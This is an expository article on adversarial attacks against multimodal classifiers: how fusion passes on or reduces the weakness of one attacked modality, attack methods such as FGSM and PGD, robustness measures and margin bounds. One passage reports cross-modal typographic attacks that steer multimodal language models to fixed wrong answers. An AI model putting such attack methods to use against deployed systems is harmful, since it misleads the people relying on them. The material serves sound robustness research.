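# Adversarial examples in multimodal classifiers: how fusion passes on or reduces the weakness of one input modality

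## Multimodal classifiers, fusion and adversarial examples

A multimodal classifier is a machine-learning model that takes in several kinds of data about the same thing and assigns one label to it. Each kind of data is called a modality, or stream. A program that sorts video clips may use the image frames, the soundtrack and a transcript of the speech; a self-driving car may detect pedestrians from a camera and a laser depth sensor. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong, with changes so slight that a person would notice little or nothing. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), early attacks of this kind date back to 1988, work on spam filters followed in 2004, and an effective method for fooling neural networks this way was discovered in 2013.

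Most research since then has dealt with a single modality, usually images. If a classifier combines several modalities and an attacker can alter only one, does the false evidence change the final label, or do the unaltered inputs correct it?

### From three streams to one label

Take a classifier that labels short kitchen clips as "wash", "cut" or "pour". For each clip it receives image frames, audio and a transcript. Each stream first passes through its own encoder, a neural network that turns the raw input into a list of numbers called features. (Audio often enters as a spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies sound at each moment, so an audio encoder can look much like an image encoder.) A fusion step then combines the features, and the last layer puts out one score per label. Karren Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*,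 write the whole thing as

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = h(g_1(x_1), g_2(x_2), \dots, g_k(x_k)),$$

where $x_i$ is the input in modality $i$, $g_i$ is its encoder, and $h$ is the fusion step with everything that follows it. In the kitchen example $k = 3$.

The scores, or logits, can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers over all labels. A clip that scores 4 for "wash", 2 for "cut" and 1 for "pour" gets probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. If the clip shows washing, the margin is 2. An attack succeeds if it pushes the margin below zero.

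Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong an output is. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. For this clip, the loss is about 0.17. An attack changes the input to increase the loss.

### Where the streams meet

Multimodal classifiers differ in how long they process each input stream separately. In *Attention Bottlenecks for Multimodal Fusion*, Nagrani, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe this for a video classifier that takes images and sound. Their model is a transformer, a network built from a stack of near-identical layers. The two streams go through the first $L_f$ of its $L$ layers separately and through the rest together. With $L_f = 0$, they mix from the start, which is early fusion. With $L_f = L$, they never mix inside the network, which is late fusion. Values in between give mid fusion. Late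 fusion was the dominant practice for video at the time, mostly because sound and images come in such different formats that it was convenient to build a separate network for each and join the results at the end. The crudest form of early fusion concatenates the raw readings before any processing, and according to *A Comparison of Fusion Techniques for Multi-Modal Human Activity Recognition* (2026), it often does worse than encoding each modality separately.

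Concatenation joins the feature vectors end to end, and the next layer weights them. Averaging takes the mean of the scores that each stream would give alone, so "wash" scores of 3, 4 and 5 become 4. Gating multiplies each stream's features by a weight computed from the input, so the soundtrack can have less influence in clips where it is noisy.

Attention lets the streams affect each other in more detail. The model splits each stream into tokens, such as image patches, spectrogram patches or words, and computes three short vectors from each token, called a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets a weight, and the model builds the first token's new representation from a weighted sum of the tokens' values. When the query comes from an image patch and some of the keys and values come from the audio, the audio changes how the model represents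 the image. In the simplest version, every token can draw on every other. Nagrani and colleagues also tried a more restricted version, in which image and audio exchange information only through a few extra tokens (four in their standard setting). In both versions, the information exchanged between streams and the weights applied to it depend on the input, part of which an attacker controls.

Papers name fusion methods inconsistently. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) calls concatenating image and text features "early fusion". *A Comparison of Fusion Techniques* calls the same operation on sensor features "late embedding fusion", and Karren Yang and colleagues call it a mid-fusion approach. For robustness, the important distinction is whether the streams exchange information before their encoders have finished. If the model combines only finished features or scores,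 a change to the image cannot affect the audio encoder's output. It makes sense to call all such designs late fusion.

### Small changes, large effects

The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. For images, this usually means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$ (a limit on the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Ordinary image files store 256 levels per colour, so a budget of 8/255 allows a shift of up to eight levels. Other norms limit the overall size of the change or the number of elements that change.

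In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain how such a small change can have a large effect. A linear model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If each of $n$ inputs shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes by the same small amount. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $m = 0.01$, the score rises by about 47. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

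Random noise with the same budget changes the score far less than the worst case, because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights in the example have the same size and each pixel moves up or down at random, the typical shift in the score is about 0.12, smaller than the worst case by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, or nearly 400. Robustness to noise is therefore very weak evidence of robustness to attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise added, and the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples.

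To find a damaging change in a real network, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, it gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction, once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

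$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\right).$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves the result back inside the budget if a step leaves it. FGSM is a single step from the clean input with $\alpha = \epsilon$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at nearly the same loss. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but acknowledged that it was not proof, since a rare input with much higher loss could still exist.

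Attackers cannot change a word by 8/255 the way they change a pixel, and the altered sentence has to keep its meaning. They replace words instead, and the budget limits how many. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a method that blanks out each word in turn, records how far the probability of the correct label falls, and replaces the word that caused the largest fall with a synonym. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) explains a widely used related method, probability weighted word saliency, which also counts how much the best available synonym would lower the model's confidence.

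### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's full design and parameters and can therefore compute exact gradients. Few real attackers have this access, but researchers study white-box attacks because they come closest to the worst case. In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't have the target model and computes the perturbation on a substitute, hoping it also works on the target. Karren Yang and colleagues tested a particularly easy version for multimodal models, in which the attacker builds an image-only classifier on the image encoder, attacks that classifier, and feeds the altered frames to the full model along with clean audio. The attacker needs no knowledge of the fusion step or the other streams.

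The most important test of a defence is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. If the defence tries to detect and discard a suspicious stream, an adaptive attacker looks for a perturbation that changes the label without looking suspicious. Karren Yang and colleagues tested a gated fusion model, trained on attacked data, on a kitchen-action task. Its accuracy was 30.6% on clean clips and 22.7% under transferred image perturbations, but only 6.2% under adaptive ones. Even evaluations intended to be adaptive can be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, all of whose inventors had tried to test them adaptively.

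### Attacking one stream

With these pieces the central object is easy to write down. A single-source attack on modality $i$ is the perturbation

$$\delta^{(i)} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon_i} L\left(f(x_i + \delta,\ \mathbf{x}_{-i}),\ y\right),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{-i}$ stands for all the other streams, which stay as they are. The definition is due to Karren Yang and colleagues (with the budget's index added here), who argue that sensors without a physical link seldom fail all at once, so one bad stream is the realistic case. A recent example is *SoundBreak* (2026), a white-box attack that alters only the audio given to models that answer questions about videos.

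Each modality has its own budget $\epsilon_i$. In their test on film reviews, Karren Yang and colleagues allowed 8/256 per pixel for video, 0.8 for audio features, and one replaced word per sentence. These amounts have no common scale, so any claim that one modality is weaker than another holds only for the budgets used. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides a common scale by perturbing the encoded features instead of the raw input, with a budget set to the same fraction of each feature vector's size. This is less realistic, since an attacker usually controls pixels and sound waves and cannot change the features directly.

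An attack on all modalities maximises the same loss over every $\delta_i$ at once, each within its own budget (Jain, Arık and Thakur's 2026 survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*). It can never do less damage than the best single-modality attack, because it can leave the other modalities unchanged. NIST concludes that defences designed only for an attack on one modality will probably not hold against attacks on several.

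A missing modality is a milder problem than an attacked one. A failed microphone leaves the kitchen classifier with less evidence for "wash", whereas an attacker who rewrites the audio can give it strong evidence for "cut". Karren Yang and colleagues could find only multimodal robustness experiments with dropped, blurred or noisy streams from before 2021, and success in those experiments does not carry over to worst-case changes.

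### Measuring robustness and training for it

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. An attack can miss damaging perturbations, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value. A weak attack misses more of them and can make a model seem more robust than it is.

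The standard way to raise it is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues put as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(\mathbf{x},y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(\mathbf{x} + \delta), y)\right].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set $S$ that most increases the loss for the current parameters $\theta$. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked inputs with their correct labels. In practice, training alternates between a round of PGD and one parameter update. With several modalities, $\delta$ has one part per stream, and whoever trains the model must choose which streams to attack and how strongly.

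Adversarial training works up to a point. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, an early version based on FGSM cut the error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best model of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy in 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model on a public leaderboard, against the stronger AutoAttack suite with a budget of 8/255. That model's clean accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Across 186 adversarially trained image models on four benchmarks, clean accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower, depending on the benchmark, than that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. Adversarial training also takes more computation, since ten steps of PGD add ten passes through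 the network to every update, and NIST warns that the amount may become prohibitive as the combinations of modalities multiply.

Even for images alone, robustness to small bounded changes remains "largely unsolved", according to *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025). In their first measurements, Karren Yang and colleagues found that a fused model with two clean streams and one attacked stream did no better than a single-stream model under the same attack. They had expected the clean streams to give the fused model at least some advantage. Two clean streams might even seem enough to correct the error. If altered frames suggest "cut" while the sound of running water and a transcript about dirty plates both suggest "wash", the model should be able to get the label right without a robust image encoder.

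## What it means to inherit or reduce a weakness

Whether the clean streams help depends on what the fused model is compared with and on what "weak" means. The "weakest modality" can mean the one that gives the lowest accuracy when a model uses it alone, the one whose evidence shifts most under a small perturbation, or the one where an attack does the most damage to the fused decision.

### Three meanings of "weakest modality"

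These meanings can pick out three different modalities. Suppose the kitchen classifier has only two labels, "wash" and "cut", and adds up the margins of its three streams after multiplying each by a fixed weight. The numbers here are invented:

| Modality | Accuracy alone | Fall in its own margin under attack | Weight in the fusion | Fall in the fused margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 70% | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
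| Audio | 55% | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Transcript | 80% | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Audio is the least accurate alone, the image margin is the easiest to move, and attacking the transcript does the most harm. If the fused margin is 2 before the attack, only the attack on the transcript changes the label. The harm depends on the product of sensitivity (how far an attack moves a stream's margin) and reliance (how much the fused decision follows that stream). Nothing in ordinary training keeps that product small. Zequn Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* that a model comes to prefer the modality that separates the classes best, and that modality may also be a vulnerable one.

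Something similar happens in real models. Karren Yang and colleagues tested a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy was 59.3% from audio alone, 69.1% from video alone and 75.2% from text alone, and fusing all three raised it to 79.8%. The fused model's accuracy fell to 56.9% when they attacked the audio, 51.2% when they attacked the video and 39.5% when they attacked the text, although the text attack replaced only one word per sentence. The more accurate a modality was on its own, the more an attack on it reduced the fused model's accuracy.

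Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, also attacked models that used only one modality. Their classifier names the musical instrument in a video from one frame and the soundtrack. Under FGSM, the accuracy of an audio-only model fell from 59.6% to zero, and that of an image-only model fell from 81.7% to 11.5%. Audio was less accurate and more vulnerable on its own, yet the fused model did worse when the images were attacked (45.2% accuracy) than when the audio was (51.9%). The test set had only 104 videos, so that difference amounts to seven videos. The same pattern appeared on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of human actions with 3,103 test clips, where the gap was ten percentage points.

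However, the drop in accuracy under attack is only a rough measure of sensitivity. When a model's correct answers have small margins, even a modest shift in the encoder's output can make them wrong. Accuracy can therefore fall to zero because small perturbations change the encoder's output a lot, because the input provides only weak evidence for the correct class, or for both reasons.

### The worst case

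An attacker who can choose one modality will choose the most damaging one. If $R_i$ is the fused model's robust accuracy with modality $i$ attacked, its worst case is

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i.$$

For the film-review model, this minimum is 39.5%. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, used the same minimum to score a car detector that combines a camera with a laser sensor, though they added random noise instead of an attack. The detector's average precision, a standard detection score, was 76.4 on clean data for the easiest cars. It stayed at about 74 with noise on one sensor but dropped to 47.4 with noise on the other. The average of the two is about 61, which hides the size of that drop. Kim and Ghosh argue that such a detector is untrustworthy however well it copes with one sensor's faults, because it will consistently fail under some conditions.

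The minimum still slightly overstates the model's robustness, because it assumes that the attacker picks one modality for the whole test set. Suppose the model labels ten clips correctly before any attack. If the image attack makes it mislabel clips 1 to 5 and the audio attack makes it mislabel clips 4 to 8, each attack leaves 50% accuracy. An attacker who picks the more effective modality for each clip makes the model mislabel eight clips, which leaves 20%. Published tables usually give one accuracy per attacked modality, which is not enough to calculate the lower figure.

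### Two reference values

A robust accuracy of 40% may be a success or a failure. It depends on what the attacked modality would have done alone and on how much the other modalities could have contributed without it. Each modality therefore needs two reference values:

- $S_i$ is the accuracy of a model that uses only modality $i$, under the same kind of attack with the same budget.
- $W_i$ is the clean accuracy of a model trained without modality $i$.

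The fused model inherits the weakness of modality $i$ if $R_i$ is close to $S_i$. It reduces the weakness if $R_i$ rises towards $W_i$, and it amplifies the weakness if $R_i$ falls below $S_i$. The recovered share puts this on one scale:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{R_i - S_i}{W_i - S_i}.$$

Suppose an image-only model has 10% accuracy under attack, and a model that uses only audio and transcript has 60%. If the fused model has 40% accuracy when its images are attacked, it has recovered 30 of the 50 percentage points between the other two models, or 60% of the gap.

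"The same attack" means the same method and budget, with the perturbation computed separately for each model. An image altered to fool the fused model may not fool the image-only model, and reusing it would make $S_i$ look too high. The models should also have the same encoders and training, or the comparison will mix the effect of fusion with the effects of other differences.

Tian and Xu published all the accuracies needed for two datasets, and the shares follow from them:

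| Dataset and attacked modality | That modality alone, attacked | Fused model, attacked | Other modality alone, clean | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC (instruments), audio | 0.0% | 51.9% | 81.7% | 64% |
| MIT-MUSIC (instruments), images | 11.5% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 70% |
| Kinetics-Sounds (actions), audio | 1.9% | 36.4% | 66.1% | 54% |
| Kinetics-Sounds (actions), images | 18.7% | 26.4% | 36.0% | 44% |

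On the instrument videos, the image attack leaves the lower accuracy but the higher recovered share. The soundtrack alone gives only 59.6% accuracy, so it cannot make up for much, but the fused model recovered a good part of what was available. The worst case and the recovered share measure different things, so it makes sense to report both. The share also becomes unstable when the references are close together. In the last row they are 17 points apart, so a one-point change in the fused model's accuracy moves the share by about six points.

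These fairly encouraging shares come from FGSM, a weak attack, and most of the apparent protection disappeared under PGD, a stronger one. In a separate comparison of attacks on the instrument videos, Tian and Xu found that PGD reduced the fused model's accuracy to 13.5% when it altered the audio and 1.9% when it altered the images. They give no single-modality results under PGD, but the share is largest if $S_i$ is zero, so it was at most about 16% for audio and 3% for images.

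The kitchen-action results of Karren Yang and colleagues are a very clear case of inheritance. Under PGD, their model with concatenated features got 0.0% of actions right whichever of its three modalities they attacked, much like a single-modality model. Models trained without the attacked modality got between 21.9% and 25.6% right. Yang and colleagues call such a model an "oracle" because using it requires knowing which modality the attacker chose.

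A fused model can beat it, although they also call it an upper bound. When they transferred perturbations from an image-only classifier, their defended model scored 24.5%, against 21.9% for the model that had no image input. An attacked stream can still carry useful information, and a model that extracts some of it does better than one without the stream. The recovered share can therefore exceed 100%, most easily when the attack is weak.

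Amplification can occur because clean streams are sometimes wrong. If a clip's soundtrack already leans towards "cut", the fused margin starts out smaller than the image margin, so a smaller perturbation is enough to change the prediction. In models whose streams exchange information early, the attack can also change how the model represents the clean streams. When Tian and Xu attacked both streams on Kinetics-Sounds, the fused model scored 8.1%, while the image-only model scored 18.7% under an image attack. This falls outside the definition above because the fused model had no clean stream, but it shows that adding a modality can make a model perform worse under attack.

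### Are the budgets comparable?

Any ranking of modalities is open to a serious objection because their attack budgets have no common scale. In the film-review test, text would have been the safest modality if the attack could replace no words instead of one per sentence, and it would presumably have looked even worse than it did if the attack could replace five. A researcher can therefore change which modality comes out weakest by choosing the budgets, and nothing about the model determines how many altered pixels are equivalent to one replaced word.

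Researchers have long known that it is, in Kim and Ghosh's words, "nontrivial to set equal noise levels for different modalities". Kim and Ghosh chose their values by experiment, with a standard deviation of about 191 brightness levels for camera pixels and 0.15 for the coordinates of laser points. More recently, *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) reported that text attacks were less effective than image attacks, while audio attacks were about as effective. It attributed the success on audio to the continuous nature of the signal, which gives the attacker more freedom. This is plausible, but the text attack could change only 10% of the tokens, or one token in a ten-token caption, and a looser limit might have made it as effective as the others.

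The feature-space budgets of Zhang and colleagues, each the same fraction of a feature vector's length, are a partial answer. They also allow tests on data with no natural limit on input changes, such as tables of hospital readings. With these budgets, video was the most vulnerable modality on CMU-MOSEI, another set of opinion videos. Karren Yang and colleagues had found that attacks on text did the most damage on their film reviews, but the data and the model differed as well, so the budget may not fully explain the difference.

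Testing with equal budgets in feature space leaves out the encoders, where much of the weakness may lie. Suppose a barely visible pixel change moves the image features by half their length, while replacing one word moves the text features by a twentieth of theirs. A test that moves both by a fifth measures only how the fusion step responds to altered features, so it will make images look less vulnerable than they are and text more vulnerable. Budgets can also be equal in either absolute or relative terms. In their feature-level test, Karren Yang and colleagues gave every modality a fixed budget of 3, which is 10% of a feature vector of length 30 but 30% of one of length 10. Zhang and colleagues also tried applying their relative budgets to the raw inputs, and acknowledge that the resulting examples may exceed the natural bounds of a modality.

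Another approach is to send the same false message through each channel. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested language models that accept text, images and sound, and pushed them towards a fixed wrong answer through the text prompt, speech, or words visible in the picture. These attacks add openly misleading content rather than small perturbations, but the content is comparable across modalities. On one benchmark, WorldSense, the text prompt was the most effective channel against Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (76.9% of attacks succeeded) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.6%). Words in the picture were the most effective against Gemini 3.7 Flash (56.7%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (49.8%). So even with the same message, the weakest modality depends on the model. It can also depend on the fusion method. When Karren Yang and colleagues mixed the film-review streams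 from the start in a transformer, audio became the most damaging modality to attack and text the least.

The recovered share compares a fused model under an image attack with an image-only model under an image attack of the same size, so it doesn't require deciding how large a change in pixels is equivalent to a given change in words. It still depends on the size of the attack. Tian and Xu found that, as the attack grew stronger, a fused model with one modality attacked became worse than an unattacked model using only the other modality. Results over a range of attack sizes are therefore more informative than any single figure.

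### Images against text in hateful memes

*Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models*, a direct comparison of the fragility of images and text from 2025, shows how easily the meanings can be confused. It used Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset, in which a classifier has to decide whether an image with a caption is hate speech. The classifier was based on CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. The study attacked the image, the text and then both, using FGSM and PGD, and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged memes that are hateful with the share of hateful memes that the classifier flags.

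| Attacked input | F1 under FGSM | F1 under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.00 | 75.00 |
| Image | 64.00 | 62.34 |
| Text | 63.55 | 62.29 |
| Both | 62.60 | 61.12 |

In the study, F1 fell under PGD by 12.66 points when images were attacked and 12.71 when text was attacked, and under FGSM the fall was again slightly larger for text. These results don't support the study's conclusion that the image side is consistently weaker and that attacks on text cause smaller declines. The study also reports that image perturbations shifted the embeddings (the encoders' output vectors) further. If so, images were easier to shift, but the two attacks harmed classification about equally. Attacking both inputs lowered F1 by only about one more point, so attacking either one alone did nearly all of the damage.

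The study then retrained one encoder on attacked inputs while keeping the other fixed. With both inputs attacked by FGSM, F1 was 62.12 after retraining only the image encoder, 64.13 after retraining only the text encoder, and 69.89 after retraining both. This supports the study's conclusion that both encoders need retraining. Under PGD, however, retraining both gave 71.39, no better than the 71.76 from retraining the image encoder alone. All of these scores are below the clean score of 75.00. Without clean and attacked scores for an image-only and a text-only classifier, we cannot tell whether the fused model inherited its weakness or reduced it.

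### When a corrupted stream is worse than none

A model trained without a modality is a useful reference partly because it shows whether attacking that modality does more harm than removing it. Suppose, for example, that in a simple additive model the images add 1 to the margin for "wash", the transcript adds 1.5 and the audio adds 1, for a total of 3.5. If the microphone fails and the model ignores the audio, the margin falls to 2.5 and the label stays correct. But an attacker who makes the audio contribute −3 lowers the margin to −0.5, which changes the label.

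Randomly corrupting one input can harm a multimodal classifier more than removing that input entirely. In *Diversity through Bounded Agreement*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that recognises 55 human actions from WiFi, millimetre-wave radar and RFID, the radio technology used in electronic tags. During testing, they degraded one signal at a time by adding noise, dropping some of its features or removing stretches of it. Partly corrupted RFID input could have this effect, and they suggest that misleading low-quality signals interfere with the fusion. They did not use an attack, and a worst-case perturbation of the same size would do at least as much damage.

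RFID alone was also by far the least accurate signal, at 41.6% in one of the two systems tested and 44.2% in the other. In the second system, adding clean RFID to the other two signals lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 90.5%. So even if a modality contributes almost nothing on clean data, faults in it, and presumably attacks on it, can still influence the decision.

Whenever the recovered share is below 100%, the defender would have done better with a model that never received the attacked modality. On Tian and Xu's instrument videos with attacked soundtracks, switching to the image-only model would have raised accuracy from 51.9% to 81.7%. But using that model for every video would lower clean accuracy from 88.5% to 81.7%, and an attacker could still target the images.

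## Late fusion: how one modality outweighs the others

In late fusion, an attack on the images cannot change the audio and text features. The fusion step therefore combines clean evidence from the audio and text with false evidence from the images, and the label depends on which has more weight.

### Concatenation as a sum

A common late-fusion design concatenates the feature vectors and applies one linear layer, which only adds up the modalities' contributions to each class score. Suppose the image encoder outputs the features (1, 2) and the audio encoder outputs the single feature 3. If the layer's weights for the class "wash" are 0.5 and 1 for the image features and 1 for the audio feature, the score for "wash" is 0.5 + 2 + 3 = 5.5. The images contribute 2.5 and the audio contributes 3.

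In general, the layer's weight matrix $W$ splits into one block per modality. With two modalities, encoder outputs $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, and constants $b$, the scores are

$$h(\mathbf{x}) = W[\phi_1;\phi_2] + b = W_1\phi_1 + W_2\phi_2 + b.$$

Averaging the scores of separate single-modality classifiers gives a sum with one term per modality. If a network instead has hidden layers after the image and audio features are concatenated, its output is not such a sum, because a hidden unit can respond to a combination of features from both.

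In *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, Zequn Yang and colleagues use this sum to work out how large a perturbation a model can withstand. For the correct label $y$ and a rival label $j$, they write the difference between the two scores as

$$M = h_y - h_j = c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta.$$

Here $\zeta_m$ is the margin of modality $m$, or how strongly its features favour $y$ over $j$. The factor $c_m$ is the reliance on that modality, which equals the length of the difference between the two labels' weight vectors in block $W_m$. The definition of $\zeta_m$ divides by this length to avoid counting it twice. The constant $\beta = b_y - b_j$ does not depend on the input, so an attacker cannot change it.

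### How much change the sum can absorb

The other quantity is the sensitivity $\tau_m$, the most that a modality's margin can move per unit of change in its input. If $d_m$ is the size of the change to modality $m$ (the square root of the summed squared changes) and $\zeta'_m$ is the margin afterwards, then $|\zeta_m - \zeta'_m| \le \tau_m d_m$.

An attack reaches the boundary between the two labels when the fused margin is zero, so $c_1\zeta'_1 + c_2\zeta'_2 + \beta = 0$. Subtracting this from the clean margin removes $\beta$:

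$$M = c_1(\zeta_1 - \zeta'_1) + c_2(\zeta_2 - \zeta'_2) \le c_1\tau_1 d_1 + c_2\tau_2 d_2.$$

When each modality has its own budget, this line implies that the rival cannot overtake the correct label as long as $c_1\tau_1\epsilon_1 + c_2\tau_2\epsilon_2 < M$. Attacking a modality can reduce the margin by up to the product of its reliance, sensitivity and budget.

To get a single radius for an attack on both modalities, Zequn Yang and colleagues apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which says that $a_1d_1 + a_2d_2$ is at most $\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2}\,\sqrt{d_1^2+d_2^2}$. With $a_m = c_m\tau_m$, the total size of any successful attack satisfies

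$$\sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2} \ \ge\ \frac{c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta}{\sqrt{(c_1\tau_1)^2 + (c_2\tau_2)^2}}.$$

If the attacker can change only modality 1, then $d_2 = 0$ and the Cauchy-Schwarz step is unnecessary:

$$d_1 \ \ge\ \frac{c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta}{c_1\tau_1}.$$

The clean modality appears only in the numerator, so its only effect is to add to the margin that the attacker has to remove. The numerator is the same whichever modality the attacker picks, so the modality with the largest product of reliance and sensitivity has the smallest safe radius.

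With more than two labels, the calculation has to cover every incorrect label, since the one with the second-highest score isn't necessarily the easiest for an attack to reach. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SAGG*, prove a similar bound for any number of modalities. Their bound is more conservative because it allows for the correct label's score falling and an incorrect label's score rising by the largest possible amounts at the same time.

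### Adding a modality can shrink the safe radius

Suppose that $\beta = 0$, the margins are $\zeta_1 = 2$ and $\zeta_2 = 1$, and the sensitivities are $\tau_1 = 4$ and $\tau_2 = 1$. Modality 1 has the stronger evidence but is much easier to move. Alone, it is safe up to 2/4 = 0.5, and modality 2 is safe up to 1/1 = 1.0. The bound gives these radii for different weights:

| Weight of modality 1 | Weight of modality 2 | Attack on both | Attack on modality 1 | Attack on modality 2 |
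|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no limit |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | no limit | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| 1/8 | 1 | 1.12 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

With equal weights, the guarantee against a joint attack is $3/\sqrt{17} \approx 0.73$, which is less than the 1.0 that modality 2 has by itself. Adding modality 1 raises the margin from 1 to 3, but its sensitivity raises the denominator from 1 to 4.12. Against an attacker who can alter only modality 1, the guarantee is still only 0.75.

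Cauchy-Schwarz also gives the weights that maximize the radius. The numerator is the sum of the products $(c_m\tau_m)(\zeta_m/\tau_m)$, so the radius is at most $\sqrt{(\zeta_1/\tau_1)^2 + (\zeta_2/\tau_2)^2}$, where $\zeta_m/\tau_m$ is the radius of modality $m$ alone. The radius reaches this maximum when $c_m$ is proportional to $\zeta_m/\tau_m^2$. In this example, the weights are then proportional to 2/16 and 1, and the radius is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.12$.

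The weights in the last row are better against an attacker who can change only one modality. They make reliance times sensitivity equal for both modalities, so neither is a better target. The worst-case radius is then 1.5, the sum of the two separate radii.

These calculations use the bound, so a real attack may need a larger perturbation than they indicate. They are exact if the encoders are linear. The joint radius adds squared pixel changes to squared audio changes, so the best weights depend on the units of each input. Comparisons between budgets have the same problem.

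No fixed weights are best for every input, because the margins vary between inputs. On another clip, modality 1 might have a margin of 4, while modality 2 gives the wrong label, with a margin of −1. The weights 1/8 and 1, which were best for the previous clip, give this one a fused margin of −0.5. The model misclassifies the clip even without an attack, although modality 1 alone would label it correctly with a safe radius of 1. A model can instead compute its weights from each input, but then the attacker can influence the weights too, and the bound no longer applies as it stands.

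### Why two clean streams can lose to one

Adding scores together does not limit how much one stream can contribute. Suppose three equally weighted classifiers choose between the labels "wash" and "cut". The clean audio and the clean transcript each favour "wash" by 3, and the attacked images favour "cut" by 20. The average margin for "wash" is (3 + 3 − 20)/3 ≈ −4.7, so the model outputs "cut" even though the two clean streams agree on "wash". In the kitchen-action tests of Karren Yang and colleagues, models that average their streams' outputs fell to near-zero accuracy.

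Averaging probabilities limits how much one attacked modality can change the result. With two labels, a margin of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 95.3% for "wash", and a margin of −20 to practically zero. If two modalities have a margin of 3 and the attacked one has a margin of −20, the average is about 63.5%, so the model predicts "wash". Pushing the attacked margin from −20 to −200 would change almost nothing, since a probability cannot fall below zero.

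Averaging can still produce the wrong label when the clean streams have low confidence. If each favours "wash" by a score margin of only 1, each gives it a probability of 73.1%, and the average with the attacked stream is 48.7%. With three equally weighted streams, the correct label is certain to win only if the two clean streams give it an average probability above 75%.

Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, proved the general rule while studying how to combine an accurate but fragile image classifier with a robust one. If the trustworthy part of the average has a total weight $\alpha$ of at least one half, a correct result is guaranteed when that part's probability for the correct label exceeds its probability for every other label by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. With equal weights, two clean streams out of three have $\alpha =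 2/3$ and need a gap of 0.5, which is 75% against 25% when there are two labels. One clean stream out of two has $\alpha = 1/2$ and needs a gap of 1, or complete certainty. Equal-weight averaging of probabilities therefore gives practically no guarantee for the many audio-visual classifiers that have just two streams.

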